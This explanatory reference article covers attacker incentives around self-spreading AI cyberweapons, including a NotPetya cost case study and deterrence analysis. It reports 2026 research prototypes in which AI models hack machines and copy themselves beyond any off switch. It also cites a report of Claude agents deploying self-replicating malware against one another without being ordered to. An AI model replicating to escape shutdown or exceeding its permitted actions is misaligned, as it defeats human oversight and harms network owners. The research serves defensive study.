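# Attacker incentives for and against releasing uncontrollable AI cyberweapons

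## What is an uncontrollable AI cyberweapon, and what does an attacker weigh before releasing one?

An uncontrollable AI cyberweapon is malicious software that uses an AI model to find and attack computers by itself, and that whoever releases it cannot reliably aim, steer or stop. Researchers built working prototypes of self-spreading AI malware on test machines in 2026. The question of who would want to release such a weapon used to be mostly hypothetical, but these results make it a practical one.

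An uncontrollable AI cyberweapon could hit anyone, including whoever releases it. Software that can break into banks and hospitals abroad can usually break into those at home or in an allied country. The attacker also risks being identified and punished, may lose income that depends on other people's computers working, and uses up hacking tools that took time and money to acquire. Some actors might still release one, including states, criminals, extremists, lone hackers and possibly misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.

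### Worms, payloads and control channels

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without further help from its author. The same worm could carry ransomware, which locks data so that its operator can demand payment for restoring it, or a wiper, which destroys data or makes machines unusable. It could also do nothing on each machine except try to spread to the next.

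A worm needs an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access to a system. Once defenders notice an attack and work out which flaw it used, the software's maker can issue a repair (a patch), and the exploit stops working on every machine whose owner installs it. An attacker who uses a rare exploit in a conspicuous, worldwide attack probably can't rely on it for later attacks.

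Many attackers also keep a control channel, a link for sending orders to malware and receiving data from it. Spies need one to collect what they steal. A worm can copy itself and cause destruction without one, but its author then can't change its behavior after release.

### Three kinds of control

An attacker can have three kinds of control over a weapon: choosing who it hits, steering it after release, and stopping its spread. An attacker may have one without the others.

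An operator who breaks into a single company by hand can choose the target, change the plan during the attack, and stop by logging off. The author of a worm with no control channel can't steer it after release, but may keep some control over who gets hit by writing rules into the code about which machines to spare. The ability to stop is the hardest to keep, because copies on thousands of machines have no shared off switch, and an order to stop reaches only the copies that are still checking for commands.

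An "uncontrollable" weapon is one whose releaser cannot reliably do these things. Rules that work in a laboratory but fail in one real network out of a hundred may be good enough for a spying tool. They may not be good enough for a weapon that copies itself, because one failure can lead to any number of further copies. A related term, "indiscriminate weapon", means one that an attacker cannot aim at a lawful or intended target and that therefore hits others as well, though it can still have an off switch.

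### Fixed worms and self-directing worms

A conventional worm carries a set of exploits that its author chose in advance. WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware worm, disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries through a single flaw, according to CleverHans, a security research group's website. It could enter only machines with that flaw, so patching the flaw was enough to halt it.

A self-directing AI worm uses an AI model to choose targets and work out its attacks as it spreads. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "generated logic", in contrast to the "encoded logic" of attacks written in advance, which fail wherever the target differs from what the worm's author assumed. The model examines each machine, devises an attack to suit it, and revises the attack if it fails, so fixing one flaw still leaves other routes open.

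Software that devises its own attacks is harder to prepare for, both for defenders and for whoever releases it. Someone who writes a worm with a fixed attack knows which flaw it uses and can quietly patch that flaw on their own networks before releasing it. Nobody can do the same for attacks the software has yet to devise. An AI model might be easier to restrain in one respect, because it can be told in ordinary language to leave certain networks alone, which is a more precise instruction than most worms have carried. But the model may not keep following that instruction through many generations of copies.

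### What researchers have shown

As recently as 2025, AI models could carry out only parts of self-replication. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on the separate skills it requires. The models did well at tasks such as obtaining computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep access to the machines they were on.

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, published the fullest demonstration in June 2026. Their prototype worm uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. They released the worm into an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, after giving each machine a common real-world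 weakness. They repeated the test fifteen times, leaving the worm alone for seven days each time.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8 percent of the network. The number of machines it copied itself to varied by about 3.2 between runs. Copies made further copies for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. This affects how quickly owners have to patch. A patch for the flaw behind WannaCry had been available for months before that worm struck, but many machines were still vulnerable.

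The worm is also hard to control because it runs its AI model on machines it has already taken over. Each new infection therefore costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can stop the worm by cutting off access to a model. The computation is spread across many infected machines, so removing any one of them does not stop the rest.

These numbers come from a network that the researchers built to be broken into, so they are a poor guide to the share of a well-run company's computers that such a worm would reach. Even there, it failed to copy itself to more than a third of the machines in a week. On the other hand, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the prototype no means of hiding, built in features to contain it, and left parts of the method out of the published paper. A malicious developer would accept none of these limits. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly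 involved in the work, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

A month earlier, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had studied the narrower question of whether a model can break into a machine and leave a complete, working copy of an AI system there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments with commercial and open-weight models. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests on the machine the model had broken into.

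Success rates rose steeply from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's rate rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. These commercial models have no access to their own weights, the huge files of numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed copies of someone else's open-weight model. The open-weight models copied themselves, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4. The percentages exclude runs in which a model refused the task, which some models did often. The largest Qwen model refused 77 times out of 124.

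Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make a copy. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, it spread to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw on each. That was a single successful chain. In the controlled version of the experiment, with the largest Qwen model, 19 percent of attempts succeeded on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third.

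A worm can spread even at success rates that low, as long as each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each copy can try fifty machines, each copy produces five more on average, and the worm grows. Even a worm whose attempts always succeed may fail to grow if administrators delete each copy within the hour.

The third result is that small models may be months away from replicating across cheaper hardware, including household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported this on October 12, 2026 in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Models with 30 billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) could already complete many of the separate steps, but made mistakes when combining them. In simplified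 tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model to all eight test machines in four of five runs and to seven in the other, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

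The replicator the researchers describe would spread slowly, with a doubling time they put at days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would take a month to become a thousand, whereas WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days. It would also have little computing power. Fifteen TV boxes at $55 each, which the researchers had set up by hand, together ran a mid-sized model at about one word every three seconds. 量子位 reports an estimate that two million such boxes, the peak size of a real network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf, would add up to roughly 40 high-end data-center chips. The idea is worrying because such a population could persist, as it has no central point to shut off.

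### Objections and replies

Critics of all three studies say the targets were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said the Palisade tests took place in environments "like soft jelly in many cases" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes these remarks from The Guardian. Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each of their targets had one simple flaw and no defensive layers, stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and had an address the model already knew. They reply that other groups are measuring progress in hacking separately, and that their own contribution is to study the copying that follows a break-in. This is a fair defense of the study, but it leaves open how often the break-in would succeed outside a laboratory.

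Anthropic's experiment drew the same complaint. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the tests left out some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics also made a sharper objection, that the model in charge ran somewhere else and so this was not self-replication at all. The model's location affects who can control the attack, because if the attacking model runs in one place, shutting that place down ends the spread. A worm that carries its own attacking model does not have that weakness, but the experiment with GLM-5.2 did not produce one.

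The other main objection is size. The files for the largest model in the Palisade study come to about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs suitable GPUs, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are also reachable and poorly defended is probably the main bottleneck, but they argue that capable models are getting smaller and GPUs more common. They accept that defenders can see a large transfer, but add that such transfers are routine in AI work. They also point out that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. This comparison somewhat overstates the worm's advantage, because the 10-day figure includes intruders who take care to stay hidden. The design that Guan and colleagues tested is a stronger answer to the size objection, because weak devices don't need their own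 model and can use the one on another infected machine.

In remarks also quoted by Futurism, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says he expects that soon no one will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques. These views are compatible, since Ladish is predicting where the technology is going and the outside experts are concerned with who will use it first.

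As of October 2026, Anthropic had found no fully uncontrolled AI replicator outside tests, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制，能在智能烤箱等物联网设备上运行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's study. That statement does not cover November and December, and a slow replicator on neglected household devices could go unnoticed for some time. In one experiment, Claude agents with conflicting assignments deployed self-replicating malware against one another without being ordered to, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*.

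### The attacker's choice

Suppose, then, that an attacker has such a weapon or could get one. The attacker is unlikely to be choosing between releasing it and doing nothing. Most attackers have other methods, and release has to beat the best of them. A simple inequality sets out the comparison. It is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Release is the better choice for the attacker when

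G − bH − aR − O > T

The letters stand for the following:

- G is the gain the attacker expects from release, whether in money, military advantage, publicity or plain destruction.
- b is the chance of blowback, meaning harm to the attacker's own side or to its allies and protectors, and H is the size of that harm.
- a is the chance that someone identifies the attacker and punishes the attack, and R is the cost of the punishment. Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, feeds into a.
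- O is the value of the exploits that the release uses up.
- T is the net gain from the best targeted attack open to the same attacker, after that attack's own risks and costs.

As an invented example, suppose G is 10, H is 8, R is 3 and O is 1, all in the same arbitrary unit, and the probabilities b and a are 0.5 and 0.8. Expected blowback is then 0.5 × 8 = 4, and expected punishment is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Release is worth 10 − 4 − 2.4 − 1 = 2.6. If a targeted attack is worth 4, the attacker chooses it, even though release would be better for them than doing nothing.

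Now give the same weapon to a country with few connected machines, so that H is 1 in place of 8. Expected blowback drops to 0.5 and release is worth 6.1, which beats 4. With the other numbers as they are, the decision flips once H falls below 5.2. Other changes to the starting case have different effects:

| Change to the starting case | Value of release | Value of targeted attack | Better choice |
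|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.6 | 4 | Targeted attack |
| H falls from 8 to 1 (little at home to damage) | 6.1 | 4 | Release |
| b rises from 0.5 to 1 (blowback certain) | −1.4 | 4 | Targeted attack |
| a falls from 0.8 to 0 (no fear of punishment) | 5.0 | 4 | Release |
| O falls from 1 to 0 (no scarce exploits used) | 3.6 | 4 | Targeted attack |
| T falls from 4 to 0 (no targeted attack available) | 2.6 | 0 | Release |

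The last row means that an attacker with no skill at targeted work may prefer release even if they are no more reckless, and no safer from blowback, than an attacker who declines it. The row for O is relevant to AI worms in particular. The prototype that Guan and colleagues built relied on common weaknesses and published flaws, so releasing it would have used up little of value. Fear of wasting good tools would therefore restrain an attacker with such a worm less than one whose conventional worm depends on a rare exploit.

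Losing each of the three kinds of control affects a different variable. An attacker who cannot choose who gets hit faces a higher b. One who cannot stop the spread faces a higher H, because the damage continues as long as the copies do. NotPetya, a 2017 worm that caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, gives some idea of the scale. Losing the ability to steer the weapon mostly lowers G, at least for an attacker who wants something specific, such as a ransom or a concession, and must be able to call off the attack in return.

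The calculation multiplies the probability of a loss by its size, so it treats an even chance of losing 8 the same as a one-in-twenty chance of losing 80. Many governments would accept the first risk and refuse the second. The calculation also omits harm to strangers, except perhaps as part of G for an attacker who wants that harm. Its values are the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. If the true value of b is 0.5 but the attacker trusts the weapon's built-in limits and estimates it at 0.1, release appears to be worth 5.8. The attacker would then release the weapon, even though the true values make that a mistake.

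## What did NotPetya cost the state that released it?

On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya worm began destroying data on computers across Ukraine. It then hit companies in more than 60 countries, including Russia, whose military had released it, according to the US and British governments. NotPetya offers more evidence than any other case about what happens to a state that loses control of a destructive worm. Most of Russia's costs can be dated and roughly estimated, and they were small compared with the damage elsewhere.

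### How an attack on Ukraine reached Russian companies

Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security scholar, examined five cyber operations from that conflict in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He describes NotPetya as part of a slow campaign to weaken Ukraine and keep it from moving closer to the European Union. He attributes NotPetya to Sandworm, a hacking group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

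Sandworm broke into the server that sent out updates for M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and hid NotPetya in an update that went to customers on June 22. Five days later the worm activated, spread to other machines on the same networks and encrypted their data. The screen showed a ransom demand, but no key could restore the files, so NotPetya was really a wiper.

Two features of NotPetya's design should have kept most of the damage in Ukraine. It first spread through software that few people elsewhere had reason to use, and it could copy itself only within a network. WannaCry, by contrast, could jump from one network to another, as Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

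But company networks cross borders. A shipping line or drug maker with a branch in Kyiv may connect that branch to its headquarters, so a single Ukrainian computer running M.E.Doc could expose offices on other continents. In a case study of the Danish shipping company Maersk, researchers at Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) stress the importance of segmentation, which means putting barriers between parts of a network. Where those barriers were weak, the worm could spread through a whole company.

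Russian companies with Ukrainian branches or partners could be infected by the same route. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, lists the state oil company Rosneft, the bank Sberbank, Home Credit and Invitro among the Russian victims.

Ukraine, Sandworm's intended target, had about 75 percent of the infections but a much smaller share of the financial damage. Its finance minister put the country's loss at 0.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), or roughly $560 million. If the worldwide damage was $10 billion, Ukraine suffered about 6 percent of it.

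### How much damage did it do?

The White House's public statement of February 2018 gave no total for the damage, only "billions of dollars", as quoted in RFE/RL's *U.S. Blames Russia For 'Destructive' 2017 Cyberattack, Vows 'Consequences'* (2018), although people often attribute the $10 billion figure to the White House. CyberScoop's article on the later US criminal charges, *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*, reported estimates of "as much as $10 billion", which makes that figure an upper bound.

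The most careful attempt to total the losses from NotPetya is *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023). Eight companies outside Ukraine that the attack hit directly reported about $1.8 billion in repairs and in lost or delayed revenue. The paper compares their customers with similar firms that the attack had not affected, and finds that the customers lost a further $7.3 billion, about four times the direct damage. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Many firms drew on bank credit to get through the disruption, and the attack led to lasting changes in who bought from whom.

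Halstead and Righetti think this total could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because rivals picked up some of the sales that victims lost, and other sales were only delayed. The German company Beiersdorf, for instance, said €35 million of its sales had been delayed from one quarter to the next. The total may be too low because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. Adding Ukraine, with an allowance for its lower incomes, brings the total to about $17 billion.

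They also divided Ukraine's official loss by an estimated 500,000 infected computers, which gives about $1,100 per machine, and scaled that cost up for richer countries. This method produced an estimate of only $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less because nobody can verify the official loss figure, which came from the finance minister. In the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary calculations".

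| Source | Method | Worldwide damage |
|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Reported losses of eight companies, plus losses of their customers | $9.1 billion |
| Halstead and Righetti, adjusting that study | Adds Ukraine, allowing for lower incomes | About $17 billion |
| Halstead and Righetti, second method | Ukraine's loss per computer, scaled by national income | About $2.6 billion |
| Johansmeyer | Losses he could trace to Ukraine or to named companies | $4.9 billion |

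Halstead and Righetti give a plausible range of $3 billion to $10 billion, although their own upward adjustment falls well outside it. The common claim of "more than $10 billion" is therefore at the top of the range.

The company figures are also uncertain. Johansmeyer's tally includes $1 billion for FedEx and its subsidiary TNT, $300 million for Maersk and about $1.7 billion for the US drug maker Merck, based on insurance data. Yet Merck disclosed an economic impact of only $260 million, presumably after subtracting what it expected from insurers. The number of infected machines is in doubt as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) gave about 200,000 worldwide. The figure of 500,000 for Ukraine alone comes from one anonymous expert whom Maschmeyer interviewed.

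### What Russia paid

The first cost came in June 2017, when NotPetya reached Russian companies. Johansmeyer estimates their losses at about $245 million, apparently the only such estimate. He started from Maersk and Merck, which lost 1 percent and 0.65 percent of a year's revenue. The same shares of revenue at Rosneft and Sberbank would be between $880 million and $1.4 billion. But Rosneft kept its oil flowing and Sberbank was well prepared, so he took a fifth of the lower figure, or about $180 million. He then added $65 million for 18 smaller victims, based on the split between large and small losses among Western companies.

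This estimate is guesswork, as Johansmeyer largely admits. He chose the one-fifth share without direct evidence and doubled the ten known victims to get the total. But his conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. It equals about 0.016 percent of Russia's GDP, and tripling it gives only 0.047 percent. By the central estimates, Ukraine lost about thirty times as much as Russia relative to the size of its economy. The Russian government also benefited somewhat from having victims at home, because it pointed to them when it denied responsibility.

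On February 15, 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, Britain publicly blamed the Russian military. The United States did the same within hours, and Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand joined them. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" (Sobczak, *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia*, 2018) and promised "international consequences". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, none of the other governments made such a promise. When asked what the consequences would be, a US official said, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive, *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018).

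The US Treasury announced sanctions a month later, on March 15, in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*. NotPetya was only one of the reasons for them. Of the 19 people sanctioned, 13 were listed because of their links to the Internet Research Agency, which had posed as American voters online. The other six were GRU officials. The United States had already sanctioned four of those six, and the GRU itself, in December 2016.

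The new penalties on the GRU therefore added only two names and a second legal basis. TASS, the Russian state news agency, noted that this was the first time the US had used a sanctions law known as CAATSA against Russians. The measures froze any property the listed people had under US jurisdiction and barred Americans from doing business with them. This mainly burdens officials who have American assets or contacts.

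More than three years after the attack, on October 15, 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) announced in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*. The department put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Prosecutors accused four of the officers of developing NotPetya, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection with NotPetya Attack*. All six lived in Russia, so a trial is unlikely, but the charges make foreign travel risky for them and show other military hackers that investigators can identify individuals as well as governments.

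### Was it an act of war?

Companies hit by NotPetya turned to their insurers, and the resulting disputes forced courts to consider whether the attack counted as war. Many property policies exclude damage from war. Merck's policies excluded loss "caused by hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, as quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation*. Once governments had blamed the Russian military, insurers could argue that the exclusion applied. The governments meant to penalize Russia by attributing the attack to it, but they also made it harder for victims to collect.

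Mondelez, which makes Oreo cookies, claimed $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, for losses that included permanent damage to 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. Zurich refused to pay in June 2018, four months after the governments' accusations, arguing that the attack was hostile or warlike (Insurance Journal, 2022). The two companies settled in late 2022, before any court had ruled on that argument.

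Merck's case went further. The worm had infected 40,000 of its computers, and the company put its losses at more than $1.4 billion. In a ruling made public in January 2022, a New Jersey judge found that the war exclusion covered only traditional, physical warfare, according to Crowell & Moring's *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023). An appeals court agreed in May 2023, with about $700 million still in dispute. The judges held that the exclusion required some involvement of military action, and said that the insurers' reading "stretched the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer limit" (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*).

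New Jersey's highest court had agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but Merck settled with them in January 2024, just before oral argument. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) noted that a decision could have set a national precedent.

These rulings interpret contracts, and courts tend to read exclusions narrowly in the policyholder's favor, so they don't determine how a government may respond to a cyberattack. But they are consistent with how governments responded to NotPetya. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and blamed a foreign military, but the US government responded with sanctions and criminal charges. This is evidence to a state considering a similar attack that it can cause billions of dollars in damage to neutral countries without provoking a military response.

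### What Russia gained

A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya disabled about 10 percent of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair. Maschmeyer studied five operations and credits only NotPetya with a measurable effect on the balance of power.

However, he found no sign that it supported any military or diplomatic move. Russia and Ukraine had agreed to another ceasefire on June 24, but clashes continued. Ukraine's association agreement with the European Union, which Russia had spent years trying to prevent, took full effect on September 1, about two months after the attack. When the Justice Department announced its charges in 2020, it accused Russia of causing unprecedented damage "to pursue small tactical advantages".

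A small gain can still justify an attack if the alternatives are worse, and Sandworm's alternatives had been disappointing. Its 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took 19 months to prepare and cut power to 230,000 people for six hours. A second attempt took 31 months, and engineers restored power in 75 minutes. NotPetya took six months to prepare. T, the value of the best targeted attack in the previous section's inequality, was therefore low.

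The value of the tools used up (O) was also low. NotPetya relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had already issued a patch, so the exploits were losing value every week. Russia mainly lost its hidden access to M.E.Doc's update server, which it might otherwise have kept for spying on Ukrainian companies.

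### Accident, accepted risk or intention?

The consequences for Russia are a warning to other states only if Russia did not expect them. There is decent evidence that the scale of the spread surprised the attackers. Analysts at the security company ESET, whom Maschmeyer cites, concluded that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities" and that it "went out of control". ESET also thinks the hackers did not expect the clean update that M.E.Doc's maker sent out shortly before the attack. Halstead and Righetti likewise classify the harm to Russian companies as unforeseen.

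Some spillover was easy to foresee, though. In May 2017 Sandworm had sent a smaller piece of malware, XData, through the same update server. It infected 134 victims. In one day's count by security researchers, 91 percent of the victims were in Ukraine and about 3 percent were in Russia. The hackers had therefore already used this route once, and it had reached Russian machines. In the same month, WannaCry had shown how far a worm using one of the leaked exploits could spread.

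Others suspect that Russia meant NotPetya to hurt foreign companies, as a warning that doing business in Ukraine is dangerous. Maschmeyer calls this plausible but finds little evidence for it, and he notes that a message open to so many interpretations is a poor one. The theory also doesn't explain why Russia would hit its own state oil company, unless it wanted to look like a victim.

The evidence best fits the view that Sandworm accepted the risk of the worm spreading beyond Ukraine. It chose an entry point that would mainly reach Ukrainian victims, which would have been unnecessary if it wanted damage everywhere. But it released the worm without any reliable way to keep it in Ukraine. It probably expected some victims in Russia and other countries, and misjudged how many there would be and how much they would lose.

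### Did the price teach restraint?

No Russian worm of comparable reach has followed NotPetya. Analysts usually conclude that blowback and attribution made Russia more careful, and Halstead and Righetti suggest that the backlash over harm to uninvolved countries may have made states less willing to use such weapons. They add that limited technical capacity or a preference for saving powerful exploits for espionage would also explain the absence of another such worm.

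Sandworm took more care with its next attack, BadRabbit, which it released on October 24, 2017, using much of the same code as NotPetya. This time the encryption was reversible, and the malware spread only when users accepted a fake software update. It reached about 200 targets. Britain and the United States did not blame Russia for NotPetya until almost four months after BadRabbit, and the sanctions came about a month later. Punishment therefore cannot explain why Sandworm became more careful, although the hackers may have feared it was coming.

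BadRabbit does not suggest much concern for Russian companies, since about 65 percent of its victims were in Russia, a far higher share than in the June NotPetya attack. The hackers seem to have wanted a weapon that did what they intended, rather than one that spared their own country. Work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, so some of its limits may have been planned before NotPetya went wrong, which weakens the evidence that the hackers were reacting to it. The 2020 indictment also covers an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, so any restraint did not extend to destructive operations in general.

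Johansmeyer, by contrast, argues that Russia's losses were too small to change its calculations, and that fear of self-inflicted harm should weigh less in decisions about cyber operations. The record mostly supports him on the size of the losses. The damage to Russia itself was minor for an economy of its size, the sanctions largely repeated earlier ones, and the indictment came late and has little chance of leading to a trial. He goes too far in saying that the victims' countries made no meaningful visible response, but Russia could bear the response they did make. If Russia did lose interest in such worms, how little it gained from NotPetya explains that at least as well as its losses do.

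His broader conclusion is harder to accept. He describes NotPetya as the closest the world has come to a worst case of spillover, but the worm could not jump between networks, and it first spread through Ukrainian software. Those limits did not protect Maersk or Merck, but they probably reduced Russia's own losses. Halstead and Righetti argue that a simple change to how it spread would have made the damage far greater. A worm that could spread between networks on its own would give its releaser no such protection, so $245 million is a poor guide to what Russia would lose by releasing one.

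## Why have states mostly avoided indiscriminate cyberweapons?

States have carried out many destructive cyberattacks since 2017, but nobody has publicly traced another worm with the reach of WannaCry or NotPetya to a government. Researchers usually attribute this to harm to the attacker's own side, the risk of punishment, fear of escalation, better uses for the same exploits, and doubts about whether such weapons achieve much. Law and norms may also contribute.

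Governments rarely explain why they did not use a weapon, so most of the evidence is indirect. The most useful cases are the ones where one of these reasons was weak or absent, because if a state held back anyway, something else must have restrained it.

### Blowback through shared software and trade

An indiscriminate worm can spread through shared software to machines in the country that released it. It can also hurt that country without infecting any machines there. If ports and banks abroad stop working, the attacker's exporters lose customers and its factories lose suppliers.

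In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye describes this economic effect as part of "entanglement". Countries are entangled when they depend on each other so much that a successful attack on one would also seriously harm the attacker. Entanglement can restrain an attacker who faces no effective defense or threat of retaliation, even if nobody finds out who was responsible. For instance, a Chinese attack on the US power grid would damage an economy that China's own growth depends on. Nye adds that a state may have an interest in keeping the internet working, whoever the victim is.

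His best evidence comes from finance. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank. The government gave up an economic weapon because of the expected blowback, so the case is only indirect evidence about cyberweapons.

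Skeptics of entanglement point to 1914, when extensive trade did not stop Europe's powers from going to war. Nye replies that most leaders expected a short war with limited costs, and that several emperors would probably have chosen differently had they foreseen losing their thrones. This defense is reasonable, but it means entanglement restrains only attackers who foresee the damage. The damage from a self-spreading weapon is unusually hard to foresee, as Sandworm found with NotPetya.

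Who makes the decision also matters. China's central bank had a say in 2009, but a military hacking unit planning a secret operation may not consult anyone responsible for the economy. Nye notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of acceptable risk.

Entanglement should therefore restrain the United States and China more than countries with few economic ties. Nye cites North Korea as a state with little to lose, but Halstead and Righetti point out that a worm could still hit China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade and gives it substantial aid. Russia was far more connected in 2017 than North Korea. Halstead and Righetti call Russia's losses from NotPetya significant and think they may partly explain its restraint since then, but Johansmeyer's estimate of those losses is small for an economy of Russia's size.

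### Attribution and retaliation

Governments can punish an attacker only if they know who it is. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally doesn't come with a return address. Attackers can work through servers in several countries, use criminals as proxies or leave misleading clues. Early guesses about who is responsible can also be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until US prosecutors charged a criminal gang.

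Investigators deal with this by comparing several kinds of evidence. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by one of Poland's national cyber response teams, describes this process after an attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025. The team identified the servers and hijacked routers the attackers had used. It then searched network traffic records for similar hijacked devices and compared the pattern with published descriptions of known groups. The best match was a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which the FBI links to Russia's FSB security service.

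The team learned less from the malware itself. One wiper resembled earlier Sandworm tools, but not closely enough for the team to name Sandworm. Another had probably been written mostly by a language model and had no distinctive features to compare. Cybersecurity Help's *Russian Sandworm APT behind DynoWiper attack on Poland’s power grid* reports that the security company ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, which is part of Russian military intelligence. The two investigations therefore pointed to different agencies of the same country. The country usually matters more than the agency to a government deciding whether to retaliate.

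Governments can add evidence from spies and intercepted communications. When the United States blamed North Korea for a 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts doubted the claim because officials had disclosed so little evidence. The doubts faded after a press leak suggested that US intelligence already had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source.

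Nye argues that deterrence does not require proof that would satisfy a court. Attackers can't know how much investigators have found, so they can never be sure that a denial will hold. He also thinks attribution is becoming easier, because governments are getting better at it and private companies now publish their own findings, which spares governments from revealing secret sources. Accusations have sometimes come faster, too. Britain and the United States took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, but less than three to blame it for an attack on the satellite company Viasat in 2022. A worldwide worm would attract far more investigators than either attack did. AI-written code could make attribution harder by removing the habits of style that investigators look for.

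Identifying an attacker deters attacks only if consequences follow. Skeptics argue that public blame rarely changes what states do, because the accused government denies everything and carries on. Plenty of evidence supports this view. The United States charged six Sandworm officers in October 2020, and 16 months later Russian hackers were wiping computers across Ukraine. In March 2026 the US Justice Department seized four web domains belonging to Iranian state hackers who pose as independent activist groups. At least two of these fake groups then set up new websites and channels, according to SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026).

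The main counterexample is Chinese theft of trade secrets. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015 the US government signaled that it was considering sanctions. That September, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal intellectual property for commercial gain. It took the threat of economic harm, as well as public blame, to get this agreement. Nye says it dramatically changed China's stated policy and "perhaps its behavior as well", while skeptics say some of the theft continued.

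All these cases involve limited attacks, and the threat of punishment may deter extreme ones more effectively. Jon Lindsay, a scholar whom Nye quotes, argues that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". If so, the many small attacks that go unpunished are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a worm that shut down hospitals on several continents. NotPetya is the closest test so far, and the response to it was mild. That supports the skeptics, although a government planning a worse attack could not be sure the response would be as mild.

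### Fear of escalation

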